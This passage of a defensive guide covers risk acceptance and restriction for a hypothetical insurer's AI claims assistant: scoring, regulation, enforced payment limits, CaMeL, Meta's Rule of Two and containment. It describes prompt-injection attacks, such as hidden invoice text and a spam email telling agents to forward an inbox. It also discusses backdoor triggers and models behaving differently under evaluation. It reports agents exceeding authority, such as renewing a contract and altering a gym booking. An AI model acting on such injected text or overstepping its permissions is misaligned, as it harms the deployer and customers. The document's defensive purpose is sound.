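Many organisations prefer to give each risk a single score. Muhammad, Yow and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, propose an elaborate way to do this. They sorted more than 1,200 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, into 29 groups of vulnerabilities. Each group receives a likelihood from 0 to 5, based on how many incidents it contains, and an impact of up to 5. Multiplying the two and dividing by 25 gives a number *x* between 0 and 1, and the score follows from two formulas:

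*U = 1 − e⁻³ˣ*

*score = 0.35U + 0.15C + 0.15G + 0.10T + 0.10E + 0.15R*

*C* is the sensitivity of the setting, *G* the level of regulation, *T* technical exposure, *E* public exposure and *R* the risk left after safeguards. Each lies between 0 and 1. For a general-purpose public assistant, Muhammad and colleagues set them between 0.60 and 0.75, and together they add 0.4375 to every score.

The relevant group for the insurer's classifier is backdoored models from public repositories. It contains 15 incidents, which gives it a likelihood of 2. With an impact of 5, *U* is 0.699 and the score is 0.682, which is "Moderate" and just below the 0.70 threshold for "High".

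This likelihood has the same weakness as the insurer's clean test. The database holds only failures that somebody noticed and reported, and a well-hidden backdoor is hard to notice. If the insurer treats the likelihood as unknown and tries every value from 0 to 5, the score ranges from 0.438 ("Low") to 0.770 ("High").

CORTEX represents uncertainty with a simulation that varies likelihood and impact by only 10% in either direction, so the simulated scores stay close together. For training-data poisoning, their standard deviation was about 0.012. The spread is narrow because Muhammad and colleagues chose narrow input ranges, so it does not show that anyone knows how often poisoning happens.

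The score also responds weakly to the size of the loss. If the insurer limited the damage from a backdoored model enough to cut its impact from 5 to 1, the score would drop from 0.682 to 0.512 and remain "Moderate". The curve for *U* flattens towards the top, although Muhammad and colleagues describe it as amplifying the most serious combinations. Raising likelihood times impact from 5 to 10 adds 0.25 to *U*, while raising it from 20 to 25 adds 0.04. With the settings for a public assistant, no vulnerability can score above 0.770, however common and harmful it is, so none can reach the "Critical" tier, which starts at 0.85. A vulnerability can reach that tier with the higher settings the paper suggests for a healthcare diagnostic tool.

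A score like this may help an organisation with a long list of known weaknesses decide which to examine first. It is a poor basis for accepting a risk, because the insurer cannot compare 0.682 with the amount it can afford to lose.

### Refuse, restrict, accept or transfer

The insurer can refuse a component, restrict it, accept the risk or transfer part of it to somebody else.

Suppose the insurer's board will tolerate an expected loss of up to 100,000 euros a year from ordinary errors, and a loss of up to 250,000 euros from any single failure. The expected 75,000 euros a year from ordinary errors is within the first limit. The insurer can accept this risk as long as its controls stop at least two-thirds of the errors, because one-third of the 300,000 euros expected without controls is 100,000 euros. A failure that could cost 1.2 million euros in a day is far above the second limit. The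 insurer must either restrict payments so that a single failure can cost no more than 250,000 euros, or not connect the model to payments at all.

Refusal can be partial, so the insurer might keep the language model for motor and property claims and leave injury claims to staff. Staff would still have to do the work the model no longer did, and they make mistakes too. If staff working alone made serious errors in 0.2% of claims, refusing the model could double the number of ordinary errors. It would still remove the risk of a hidden trigger, so the insurer may have to accept more small losses to protect itself against a large one.

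### What indemnities and insurance transfer

An indemnity is one party's promise to cover certain losses of another. The National Law Review's *Updating the Boilerplate and Post-Signature Governance* (2026), a guide for customers of AI vendors, recommends indemnities for intellectual property claims and data breaches, and for biased or inaccurate outputs where possible. It warns that vendors may refuse to cover biased or inaccurate outputs, and suggests using a refusal as leverage to negotiate better error detection or human review. That could be a good exchange for the insurer, because inaccurate drafts are its main everyday risk and a control that stops them also protects policyholders.

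Indemnities mostly cover claims by third parties, whereas an overpaid insurance claim is the insurer's own loss. The insurer would therefore need a warranty that the model's outputs are accurate. The guide recommends asking for one, but a large model provider seems unlikely to give it.

Contracts also cap what the provider pays, usually at some multiple of the customer's fees. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, gives the cap as twelve months of fees. If the insurer pays its model provider 60,000 euros a year and loses 1.2 million, it could recover at most 5% of the loss under that cap. The guide describes a compromise called a supercap, which sets a higher cap for particular kinds of harm. A supercap of three times the annual fee would still leave the insurer with a loss of at least 1,020,000 euros. The insurer has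 nobody to negotiate with over the free classifier, and open licences commonly disclaim liability.

Insurance may cover less than a deployer expects. According to American Banker, Verisk's ISO, which writes standard policy wordings for US insurers, issued amendments effective 1 January 2026 that let insurers exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies. The amendments are optional, so a deployer has to check whether its own policy includes one. The article also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025. The rise must have started from a small number, since ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, but it suggests why insurers want the exclusion.

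General liability policies mainly cover other people's claims for injury, property damage and similar harm. Even without the exclusion, they would not usually reimburse the claims insurer for money it paid to the wrong person. The insurer would have to rely on crime or cyber cover, and check whether that cover applies when its own system authorised the payment.

In the formula, all of these arrangements reduce only the insurer's share of the loss per error. They don't help a policyholder whose valid claim the model rejected, unless that person notices the error and complains successfully.

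### Legal responsibility

A contract with a provider does not usually relieve the deployer of its duties to customers and regulators. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) looked at the EU AI Act and at UK rules for online content platforms, data protection and financial services. They found that regulators generally assume a firm knows the risks of its activities and can control them. A firm that uses inherited AI may be unable to do either, because its suppliers may keep a risk confidential or be unaware of it, or because the risk may arise only once the firm combines their products.

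Reed and colleagues propose that the firm keep primary responsibility, and that regulators take more account of what developers and integrators contributed to the risk. A deployer cannot rely on this proposal yet.

They also point out that legal responsibility for a failed machine or an agent's actions depends on whether the failure was foreseeable and what precautions the firm took. An insurer that has written in its gap register that its classifier may respond to an unknown trigger can hardly claim later that it did not foresee one. The register will probably help the insurer only if each entry also lists a precaution the insurer actually took. Keeping no register would be a weak defence, since a court could still ask what a careful insurer would have foreseen.

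Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to manage its risks throughout its life. The provider must judge both the residual risk from each hazard and the overall residual risk to be acceptable. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider.

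The Act's "provider" here is whoever puts the whole system into service under its own name. The insurer wrote its claims application, so both articles would apply to the insurer if the application were high-risk. That seems doubtful, because Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance but does not mention claims handling. The duties have not started in any case. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU law already regulates (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026).

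NIST's framework is voluntary and broader. It calls on organisations to document the residual risks to downstream buyers and end users. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) reproduces other relevant parts, under which an organisation should determine and document its risk tolerance, map the risks of all components, including third-party software and data, and record any risk that it cannot measure. If a system's risk is unacceptable, development and deployment should stop safely until the organisation can manage that risk. The framework gives no figure for acceptable risk, so the insurer has to set its own, as its board did with the 100,000 and 250,000 euros.

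### How US bank regulators treat bought models

US bank regulators have published guidance on model risk since 2011. It does not apply to a European insurer, but banks also depend on models they bought and cannot fully inspect. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 text with SR 26-2, named after the Federal Reserve's letter.

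The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) accepts that a vendor may not hand over the code, data or methodology behind a model. The bank should still try to understand the model's design, development data and performance, validate it or have an outside party do so, and keep comparing its results with real outcomes. The guidance says material risk can remain even after rigorous validation.

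A bank normally validates a model before first using it. If it has an urgent business need to start earlier, it should pay more attention to the model's limitations, tell the relevant people about them, and choose suitable controls, such as limits on use or closer monitoring. A deployer adopts residual controls for the same reason. But the bank expects to complete its validation, whereas the insurer will never complete validation for the trigger in its classifier.

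A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI (systems that plan and act with some independence) as "novel and rapidly evolving". If the insurer were an American bank, the guidance would probably cover its document classifier. It would not cover the language model that drafts decisions, and the connector that pays out the money would not count as a model. Under the same footnote, a bank's general risk management should determine the controls for anything the guidance leaves out.

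The guidance is also weaker than the text it replaced. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, up from $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). Banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The agencies promised a formal request for information "in the near future" in the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the new guidance. The request would also cover the generative and agentic systems that the guidance leaves out. In June, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* still described the request as planned and reported, from unnamed sources, that examiners were already asking banks about vendors, kill switches and contingency plans. The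 agencies do not appear to have issued the joint request by the end of November 2026. The FDIC has issued its own request, but it concerns the agency's IT examinations, according to FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*.

The OCC has since addressed the excluded systems on its own in *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners issued on 4 November. "Super intelligence" is the current US administration's term for artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new requirements. According to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), its main principle is that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A simple rule-based program that can start transactions may therefore present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

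Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) lists the factors examiners may consider, including whether an action is reversible, how much autonomy the system has and whether it relies on third-party models. The framework sorts uses into four illustrative tiers and prescribes no scoring formula. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes the lowest tier as uses under human control that expose no customer or financial data, and the highest as systems with significant autonomy that could affect customers or finances.

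This tiering is much closer to maximum loss than to a composite score. A bank needs to know only what a system can do and who can stop it to place it in a tier, even if it doesn't know how often the system fails. By this test, the insurer should worry about its connector before its language model.

### The acceptance record

Whoever accepts a risk should have the authority to incur a loss of that size. A head of claims who may commit 250,000 euros can accept a risk with a maximum loss of 250,000 euros, and anything larger has to go to someone more senior. The person who chose the component shouldn't accept the risk, and neither should a committee, because that makes it hard to say later who decided.

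Before a decision to accept the risk is final, someone other than the person making it should try to find fault with it. SR 26-2 calls this effective challenge, which requires expertise, enough independence to be objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get things changed. A junior analyst who spots a flaw but cannot delay the launch lacks that standing.

The insurer's record for the hosted language model might look like this.

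| Entry | What the insurer records |
|---|---|
| Component | The hosted language model, in the dated version that the insurer tested |
| Permitted use | Drafting decisions and letters for motor and property claims, but not injury claims |
| Evidence | No serious errors in 3,000 settled claims; controls stopped 75 of 100 planted errors |
| Ordinary errors | Up to 300,000 euros a year before controls and 75,000 after, against a tolerance of 100,000 |
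| Maximum loss | 1.2 million euros per working day without payment limits; no launch until limits bring it below 250,000 |
| Remaining unknowns | Silent updates, responses to triggers, bias that past decisions share |
| Who bears the loss | The insurer for overpayments; policyholders for wrongly rejected claims |
| Transfer | At most 60,000 euros from the provider; the insurer assumes no insurance payment |
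| Challenge and signature | The risk manager challenges the estimate, and the head of claims signs |
| Expiry | Twelve months after signature, or earlier if a review trigger occurs |

The entry on who bears the loss matters because the head of claims can sign to accept the insurer's losses but not those of policyholders, who have not agreed to them and may never learn of them. The insurer should at least give policyholders a simple way to have a person reconsider a rejected claim.

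Some review triggers follow from the estimate. If the controls stop fewer than two-thirds of the planted errors in a new exercise, the expected loss exceeds the board's tolerance. The estimate also allows for about 50 errors a year getting past the controls, or roughly one a week. At that rate, four or more would occur in the same week by chance about once a year, which is rare enough for the insurer to investigate every time.

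Changes in the system or its surroundings also trigger a review, including a new model version, an extra permission, an unfamiliar type of document or new contract terms. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* notes that vendors may add AI functions or alter the underlying model without changing the customer's contract, so the insurer cannot rely on contract renewals to prompt the review. If nobody has renewed the risk acceptance by its expiry date, the model should lose its permission to work on claims, and the claims should go back to staff.

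## Restricting what the component may do

Under its acceptance record, the insurer cannot start using the hosted language model until limits bring the maximum loss below 250,000 euros. Deployment restrictions can provide much of that reduction. The insurer has to decide which tasks the claims assistant (the three inherited components working together) may do, and what data, tools and authority those tasks require. It must also decide which actions need a person's approval, which versions to run, and how quickly to expand the assistant's use.

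### Instructions and enforced limits

The insurer could instruct the language model never to pay more than 300 euros. It could also set the payment system to reject any larger payment from the assistant's account. The payment system's limit applies even if the model doesn't follow the instruction.

A model may disobey its instructions because it misunderstood them, because it has a backdoor, or because of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads. For example, a claimant might add a line in tiny print to a repair invoice telling the model to approve the claim. According to Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), prompt injection is an unsolved weakness in all large language models. In an experiment reported in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a model restricted only by its instructions let through 53 of 59 attempts to get round them.

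*Bounded Agents* (2026) tests enforced limits on the assumption that an attacker already controls the model, which is the assumption that matters most for an inherited component. The researchers used AgentDojo, a common test in which AI agents carry out office tasks with simulated tools, and inserted a malicious action after each agent's first legitimate one. With limits enforced outside the model, they observed no successful data theft. The limits reduced utility, the usual measure of how many tasks an agent completes, by 8.6 percentage points.

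Instructions are still worth writing, because a model that usually follows them will run into the enforced limits less often. But they shouldn't be the only safeguard against a serious loss.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to enforce each limit as close as possible to the effect it controls. If the insurer checked payments only in its claims application, a compromised connector could bypass the check and issue a payment. The insurer should therefore enforce the limit in the payment system, after the request has passed through the connector.

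### Tasks and data

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The directorate wrote it with five other government cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance also suggests considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or abolishing the task may be less risky.

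A reasonable reading of this advice is that the insurer's assistant may act alone only where a mistake would be small and easy to undo. A strict reading would rule the assistant out, because it handles personal data and money. But the agencies are mainly concerned with systems that act without continuous human intervention, and a model that only drafts letters for staff is closer to ordinary generative AI. The agencies also describe approval procedures for high-stakes actions, which would be pointless if agents never took part in such actions.

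The insurer has already limited the language model to motor and property claims. The claims application can enforce this limit by withholding any file in which the claimant reported an injury. It should rely on the claimant's answer on the claim form, not the classifier's label, because the classifier may be wrong or have a backdoor. Staff must then go on handling injury claims by hand. The limit is failing if medical reports keep turning up in motor files or staff start using the assistant to answer complaints.

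For each permitted task, the insurer decides what the model may read. To draft a decision on a broken windscreen, the model needs the claim form, the invoice and the terms of the policy. It doesn't need the policyholder's other claims, or their bank account number, which ordinary software can add to the payment later. Limiting what the model reads matters more for a hosted model than for the classifier, because everything the hosted model reads leaves the insurer's computers. OpenAI's guide points out that requiring approval before an agent sends a message does nothing about the sensitive data the agent has already read.

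Narrow data access makes some drafts worse. The model can't detect that the same windscreen broke last month without access to the earlier claim, so the insurer would need separate software to look for duplicates. Staff who find the drafts unhelpful may start pasting in the missing documents themselves, which is the clearest sign that the data limit is too tight or that nobody has explained it.

### Tools, accounts and authority

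The agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and keeping a registry of trusted third-party components. Each agent should also have its own identity, with only the permissions its task requires. If the insurer's assistant used a claims handler's account, it would have all of that person's permissions, and no one could tell from the logs which of them had acted.

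An assistant with its own account might be allowed to read open claims, save drafts and submit payments, but not to change a policyholder's bank details. Somebody then has to review each new tool before the assistant can use it, which can frustrate staff when a supplier has just released something useful. Shared passwords and repeated refusals in the logs are signs that staff have found a way round the wait, although refusals can also mean that the list of permissions lacks something the task needs.

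Approving a tool does not settle what the assistant may do with it. OpenAI's guide gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices can still be processed. The supplier is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, but nobody authorised the agent to enter into a contract. The insurer can avoid this by letting the assistant make payments only against an open claim.

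The board's loss limit of 250,000 euros determines how much the assistant may pay without approval. Suppose it may pay up to 300 euros per claim. If it wrongly paid the maximum on all 800 claims that arrive in a day, the insurer would lose 240,000 euros, just under the limit. A threshold of 500 euros would allow a loss of 400,000 euros.

This calculation assumes one payment per claim and no backlog. With 2,000 open claims, the 300-euro threshold would allow a loss of 600,000 euros, so the insurer also needs a daily cap on total payments, a containment measure.

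Ordinary errors on small claims are much less worrying. Suppose 30% of claims, or 60,000 a year, are for 300 euros or less and average 200 euros. At the 0.1% error rate, they would include 60 serious errors a year, costing 12,000 euros even if no control stopped any of them. Errors on the other 140,000 claims would cost 72,000 euros after the existing controls. The residual loss would therefore rise from 75,000 to 84,000 euros a year, which is within the board's tolerance of 100,000. Staff would have 60,000 fewer payments a year to approve.

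Dishonest claimants can also exploit the threshold by asking for slightly less. A growing number of claims for 290 or 295 euros would suggest that people have worked out what it is.

### Human approval

*ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) described an AI assistant that changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it.

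The six agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action before an agent carries it out, and to review actions where an error would do serious damage, such as deleting critical records. The designers or operators should decide which actions these are. If the insurer relied on the model to flag its own risky payments for approval, a hijacked model could leave them all unflagged.

For the insurer, payments above 300 euros need staff approval because of their size. Rejections need it because a policyholder who receives one may give up a valid claim. Before approving a payment, the staff member should see the amount, the payee and the evidence, since they cannot check a payment request that lacks these details. The approval should cover that exact payment and lapse if any detail changes.

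Approval takes staff time and becomes less reliable the more it is used. Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* that frequent confirmation requests cause fatigue and that people tend to ignore them. An approval rate near 100%, with most decisions taking a few seconds, suggests that staff have stopped reading the drafts. The insurer can check by planting drafts that contain errors, as it did when estimating how many errors its controls stop.

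Making an action reversible can reduce the need for approval. The insurer could hold small payments until the next morning, so that staff can cancel them if something looks wrong. Policyholders would wait a day longer for their money, but the agencies advise "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains" until security practices and standards mature.

### Fixed versions and staged release

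Any component under these limits may change. The insurer can set its software to load a classifier file only if the file's hash matches the approved one. For the hosted model, the insurer can only request a dated version and trust the provider to supply it.

Fixing the version blocks security fixes as well as unwanted changes. The agencies ask organisations to keep third-party components up to date and to run only approved versions. Organisations can do both only if somebody tests updates promptly, and a growing gap between the approved version and the current one shows that nobody is. Some variation in results is normal for language models, but if the same test claims produce clearly different results under an unchanged version label, the version may not be fixed.

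The agencies also recommend phased deployment, in which an agent's access and independence increase gradually and decrease after failures. The insurer might begin by having the assistant draft decisions that staff see only after making their own. It could then use the assistant on 40 claims a day, 5% of the total, with a person approving every payment. At that rate, collecting another 3,000 claims would take 75 working days. The assistant would start paying small claims alone only after it had handled all motor and property claims under supervision.

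Most of the savings would therefore arrive months later. Staged release fails when a project team moves the assistant to the next stage on the planned date although nobody has looked at its results. Teams with a public launch date are especially likely to do this.

Even a carefully staged release provides little evidence about backdoors, because an attacker can wait until a person no longer checks every payment. The agencies also warn that some models behave differently when somebody is evaluating them. The limits in the final stage therefore still have to keep the maximum loss to an amount the organisation can afford, even if the earlier stages revealed no problems.

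### How permissions accumulate

Permissions also grow when nobody has planned a new stage. The agencies describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts "to reduce friction". It reviews these permissions only at the start. Other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the procurement agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

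An update can have the same effect. OpenAI's guide warns that a read-only connector may be able to write or send data after an update. The insurer's connector, for instance, might start out sending letters and later gain a function that searches the whole mailbox. The guide advises keeping any new function switched off until the person responsible for the connector has reviewed it.

That person has to consider combinations of permissions as well as single ones. As Odersky and colleagues point out, an agent could read a secret in one permitted step and send it out in another. Searching the mailbox and emailing claimants may each be acceptable, but together they would let the assistant email one policyholder's letters to another.

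The insurer can give every permission an owner and an expiry date, and remove those the assistant hasn't used for three months. Some will turn out to be needed once a year, and it is acceptable for the assistant to fail at an inconvenient moment as a result. If a permission appears in the connector's settings but not in the acceptance record, or if nobody can explain it, the reviews are not working.

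### Separating the model that reads from the model that plans

So far, the same language model has read the claimant's documents and decided what to do about them. A stronger design gives these jobs to different models. The best-known example is CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. CaMeL builds on his own design, so he is not a neutral observer, but he is open about the connection.

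In one of his examples, a user asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting. A privileged model receives this request but never receives the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder to that address.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. To extract the address, it calls a quarantined model that can read the email but has no tools, and accepts only an answer formatted as an email address. It also records that the address came from an untrusted source. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks a policy the user has set. If the recipient is on a trusted list, it sends the reminder. Otherwise, it can ask the user for approval.

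Suppose the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The privileged model has already written the program and never reads the instruction, so the inbox is not forwarded. The attacker could still trick the quarantined model into returning the wrong address, which was the weakness of Willison's original design. The policy check is meant to catch this.

The separation also helps against some backdoors. A trigger in a claimant's document would reach only the quarantined model, which cannot pay anybody.

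The insurer would have to decide how far to trust what the quarantined model returns. A policy that barred all data from untrusted documents would stop the assistant from paying any claim, because the amount of the loss comes from the claimant's invoice. The policy could instead accept the amount from the invoice but take the bank account only from the insurer's own records. A hidden instruction could still change the amount from 90 euros to 290, and the insurer would have to rely on the payment threshold to limit the damage.

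### What the separation costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), a response from a security company, reports that CaMeL completes about two-thirds of AgentDojo tasks. The rate can be much lower where tasks depend on data from untrusted sources. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that CaMeL completed 7 of AgentDojo's 21 workplace-chat tasks with its policies switched on. A comparable system completed 8 of the same tasks with its policies on, down from 15 with them off.

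*SPA* (2026) tests another design that plans before reading untrusted data, and shows why task completion falls. Without rules on data flow, the system completed 53% of AgentDojo tasks and four attacks succeeded, all in banking. With the rules, none of 949 attacks succeeded, but completion fell to 29%. The checks stopped about half of all attempts, usually because the plan passed untrusted data to a tool that required trusted data. The insurer would have the same problem with its invoices.

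A fixed plan also fails when the task changes partway through. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to revise its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, for example because a shop's website asks the agent to log in before it can pay. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four main models tested. No attack succeeded either, but this is little evidence that CaMeL is secure, because it completed no tasks. With no defence, GPT-4o completed 53% of the tasks, and 38% of the attacks on it succeeded.

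This was close to a worst case for CaMeL. Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, although a deployer might handle an unexpected step that way. Settling a windscreen claim involves much the same steps every time, so the insurer would probably lose far less than these results suggest, and it could pass unusual claims to staff. CaMeL would be a poor fit for an assistant that had to investigate suspicious claims.

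Newer designs try to recover some of the lost usefulness. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) presents a defence that hides the untrusted parts of a web page from the agent. The agent can ask a quarantined model about the hidden parts, but the answer must be a number, a date, true or false, or a choice from a fixed list. On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with the defence as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. The security guarantee holds only if the untrusted parts are labelled correctly and the site owner is honest. Labelling is easier for the insurer, which can treat everything a claimant sends as untrusted.

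Odersky and colleagues use a compiler to check the agent's program before it runs. The compiler rejects any program that could pass classified data to a tool that can send it out. They report no significant loss in task performance, but the insurer would have to build its tools around a specialised programming language.

CaMeL leaves several gaps. Tallam and Miller note that it trusts the user's request and does not inspect its final output, so a summary could repeat a planted instruction to a human reader. The quarantined model can also return a plausible but wrong value, and the policies may contain mistakes. Willison thinks writing and maintaining those policies is a serious burden, and after two decades in application security he still finds such rules hard to think through.

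### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's rule requires much less engineering. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not operate on its own. It needs human approval or some other reliable check.

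Meta's main example is an email assistant that reads a spam message telling it to collect private emails and forward them to an attacker. The theft requires the assistant to read untrusted messages, access private emails and send mail out, so removing any one of these abilities prevents it. The assistant could read messages only from trusted senders, work without access to the real inbox, or send mail to untrusted recipients only after a person has checked the draft.

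The insurer's assistant has all three properties. It cannot work without untrusted documents and private data, because claims consist of both, so the insurer has to restrict its actions. Paying only into the account on the policy, which resembles Meta's option of trusted recipients, would stop a stranger from diverting money, but not a dishonest policyholder, who sends in the documents and also owns the account. The insurer therefore still needs human approval above the 300-euro threshold.

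The insurer might also split the work into two sessions, one that reads documents and one that makes payments. This helps only if the sessions exchange very little. If the first writes a free-text summary for the second, the summary can carry over an instruction hidden in a document. Passing on only numbers, dates and choices from a fixed list would prevent that.

Meta gives no test results for the rule and acknowledges risks it doesn't cover, including agents' own mistakes, excessive privileges and false statements in an agent's answers. A user may also approve a dangerous action without reading it. The rule leaves a further gap for inherited components because it is designed for attacks that arrive through untrusted input. An agent that reads only trusted data and can make payments satisfies the rule, but a backdoor in it could respond to something as ordinary as a date.

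### Restrictions that staff work around

The usual objection to these restrictions is that an assistant with so many limits is hardly worth having, and that staff will turn to tools without limits. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in companies adopting agents, warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push users towards "less governed alternatives". This risk is real, because a claims handler who pastes a file into a personal chatbot account bypasses the data limit, the version control and the logs.

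In *Agent-Sentry*, Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026) criticise CaMeL as expensive and rigid, and propose a looser system that learns from past runs which actions are normal. On two combined test sets, it blocked 94.3% of prompt injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

At the insurer, a 5% false-alarm rate would stop about 40 legitimate claims a day. An attacker who submitted 20 claims, each with an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, would have a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. A learned limit like this is a useful addition to an enforced one but cannot replace it.

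A better reply is to restrict the assistant's authority to act more tightly than the help it can give. Most of the time it saves probably comes from reading files and drafting letters, which it can do without permission to make payments. OpenAI's guide also recommends telling operators which limit blocked a task and what evidence would justify an exception. If claims handlers keep requesting the same exception, the insurer can test it and, if the results are good, change the rule. The insurer should also offer them an approved tool for the work they were taking elsewhere.

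Some tasks require untrusted text, private data and freedom to act at the same time. For these tasks, the insurer can't have both automation and assurance, and on the agencies' advice it should give up the automation.

### What the insurer's assistant may do

The limits below apply once the staged release is complete. Until then, a person approves every payment.

| Task | Permission | How the insurer enforces it |
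|---|---|---|
| Sort incoming documents | Alone | The classifier can attach labels but has no access to payments |
| Extract amounts and dates from motor and property claims | Alone | The model that reads the documents has no tools and can return only numbers, dates and fixed categories |
| Draft decisions and letters | Alone | Drafts go to a folder from which the assistant cannot send |
| Acknowledge a claim | Alone | Ordinary software sends a standard letter to the address on the policy |
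| Pay up to 300 euros | Alone | The payment system allows one payment per claim, only to the account on the policy, and holds it overnight |
| Pay more than 300 euros | With approval | The payment system waits for a staff member to approve the exact amount and payee |
| Reject a claim or reduce the amount | With approval | The letter system sends nothing until a staff member approves the decision |
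| Ask a claimant for further information in its own words | With approval | A staff member sends the message |
| Decide an injury claim | Not allowed | The claims application does not send these files to the language model |
| Change a policyholder's bank details | Not allowed | The assistant's account can't edit policy records |
| Sign or renew a contract | Not allowed | The payment system rejects payments that do not belong to an open claim |
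| Add tools, change its own permissions or delete logs | Not allowed | Only administrators' accounts can do this, and the assistant has no access to them |

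## Containing a component that has failed

The limits on the claims assistant apply to its normal work. For containment, the insurer assumes that a component is already misbehaving, whether because of a backdoor, a bad update or an attacker, and must limit the damage until somebody stops the component.

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) designs protections for AI agents that run on Kubernetes, a common system for managing programs across many machines. The design assumes an attacker controls which tools the agent uses and what it does with them, so no protection may depend on the model behaving well. The paper is a single-author design study and reports no measurements.

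The insurer likewise assumes that the classifier attaches whatever label would help a thief, that the language model drafts whatever would get money paid out, or that a stranger holds the connector's credentials.

### Isolation and outgoing connections

Isolation limits how far a failure can spread. The insurer runs the classifier on a separate machine, which receives documents and returns labels. If the model file contains malware, the insurer loses that machine and has to recheck the labels it produced, but the malware should not reach the policy records or the payment system.

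Many organisations isolate programs in containers, which share the core of the operating system (the kernel) with the host machine, so a single flaw in the kernel can let a program escape. Podala Narasimha recommends stronger isolation for untrusted code, using an extra kernel or a small virtual machine of its own, though this can slow some programs down. Google and Microsoft offer this as part of their managed Kubernetes services. Amazon did not in late 2026, so its customers had to install and patch the isolation software themselves.

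The insurer can isolate the part of its own application that calls the hosted language model, but not the model itself. It can give that part of the application access to only the files for the current claim.

Limits on outgoing connections restrict where a component can send data. The usual method is to block every destination except a short list of named ones. The classifier doesn't need to connect to any. The claims application needs the model provider, the payment system and the mail server, so a malicious package inside it could not send claim files straight to its author's server. Some legitimate functions will break at first, because programs often fetch updates from the internet without anyone noticing. Data can also still leak through an allowed destination, for example if the application emails a claim file to the wrong claimant.

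### Short-lived credentials

Suppose somebody copies the connector's payment key, which is valid for a year. The thief can use it until the insurer notices. If the insurer instead issues tokens that expire after an hour and work only for payments on open claims, the thief has at most an hour and can target only those payments.

Short-lived credentials limit how long stolen access stays useful. They do little to contain a component that is still running, because it receives a new token when the old one expires. To cut off its access, the insurer also has to stop issuing it new tokens.

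Podala Narasimha would also keep credentials out of the model's input. Ordinary software would hold them and make the calls that require them, so the model would have no credentials to leak.

### Caps and the maximum loss

A cap limits the total a component can spend or do in a given time. For payments, the maximum loss then depends on only two numbers:

*maximum loss = most the component can pay per day × days before somebody stops it*

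How quickly the insurer detects the problem depends on its monitoring. If detection takes three days, the assistant, with unrestricted authority to pay, could pay 800 claims a day at 1,500 euros each, which is 1.2 million euros a day and 3.6 million over the three days. The loss would be greater if it paid more than the ordinary amount per claim.

| Payments the assistant can make alone | Maximum loss in one day (euros) | Maximum loss in three days (euros) |
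|---|---|---|
| Average amounts on every claim, no cap | 1,200,000 | 3,600,000 |
| Up to 300 euros per claim, no cap | 240,000 | 720,000 |
| Up to 300 euros per claim, daily cap of 60,000 | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Up to 300 euros per claim, daily cap of 20,000 | 20,000 | 60,000 |

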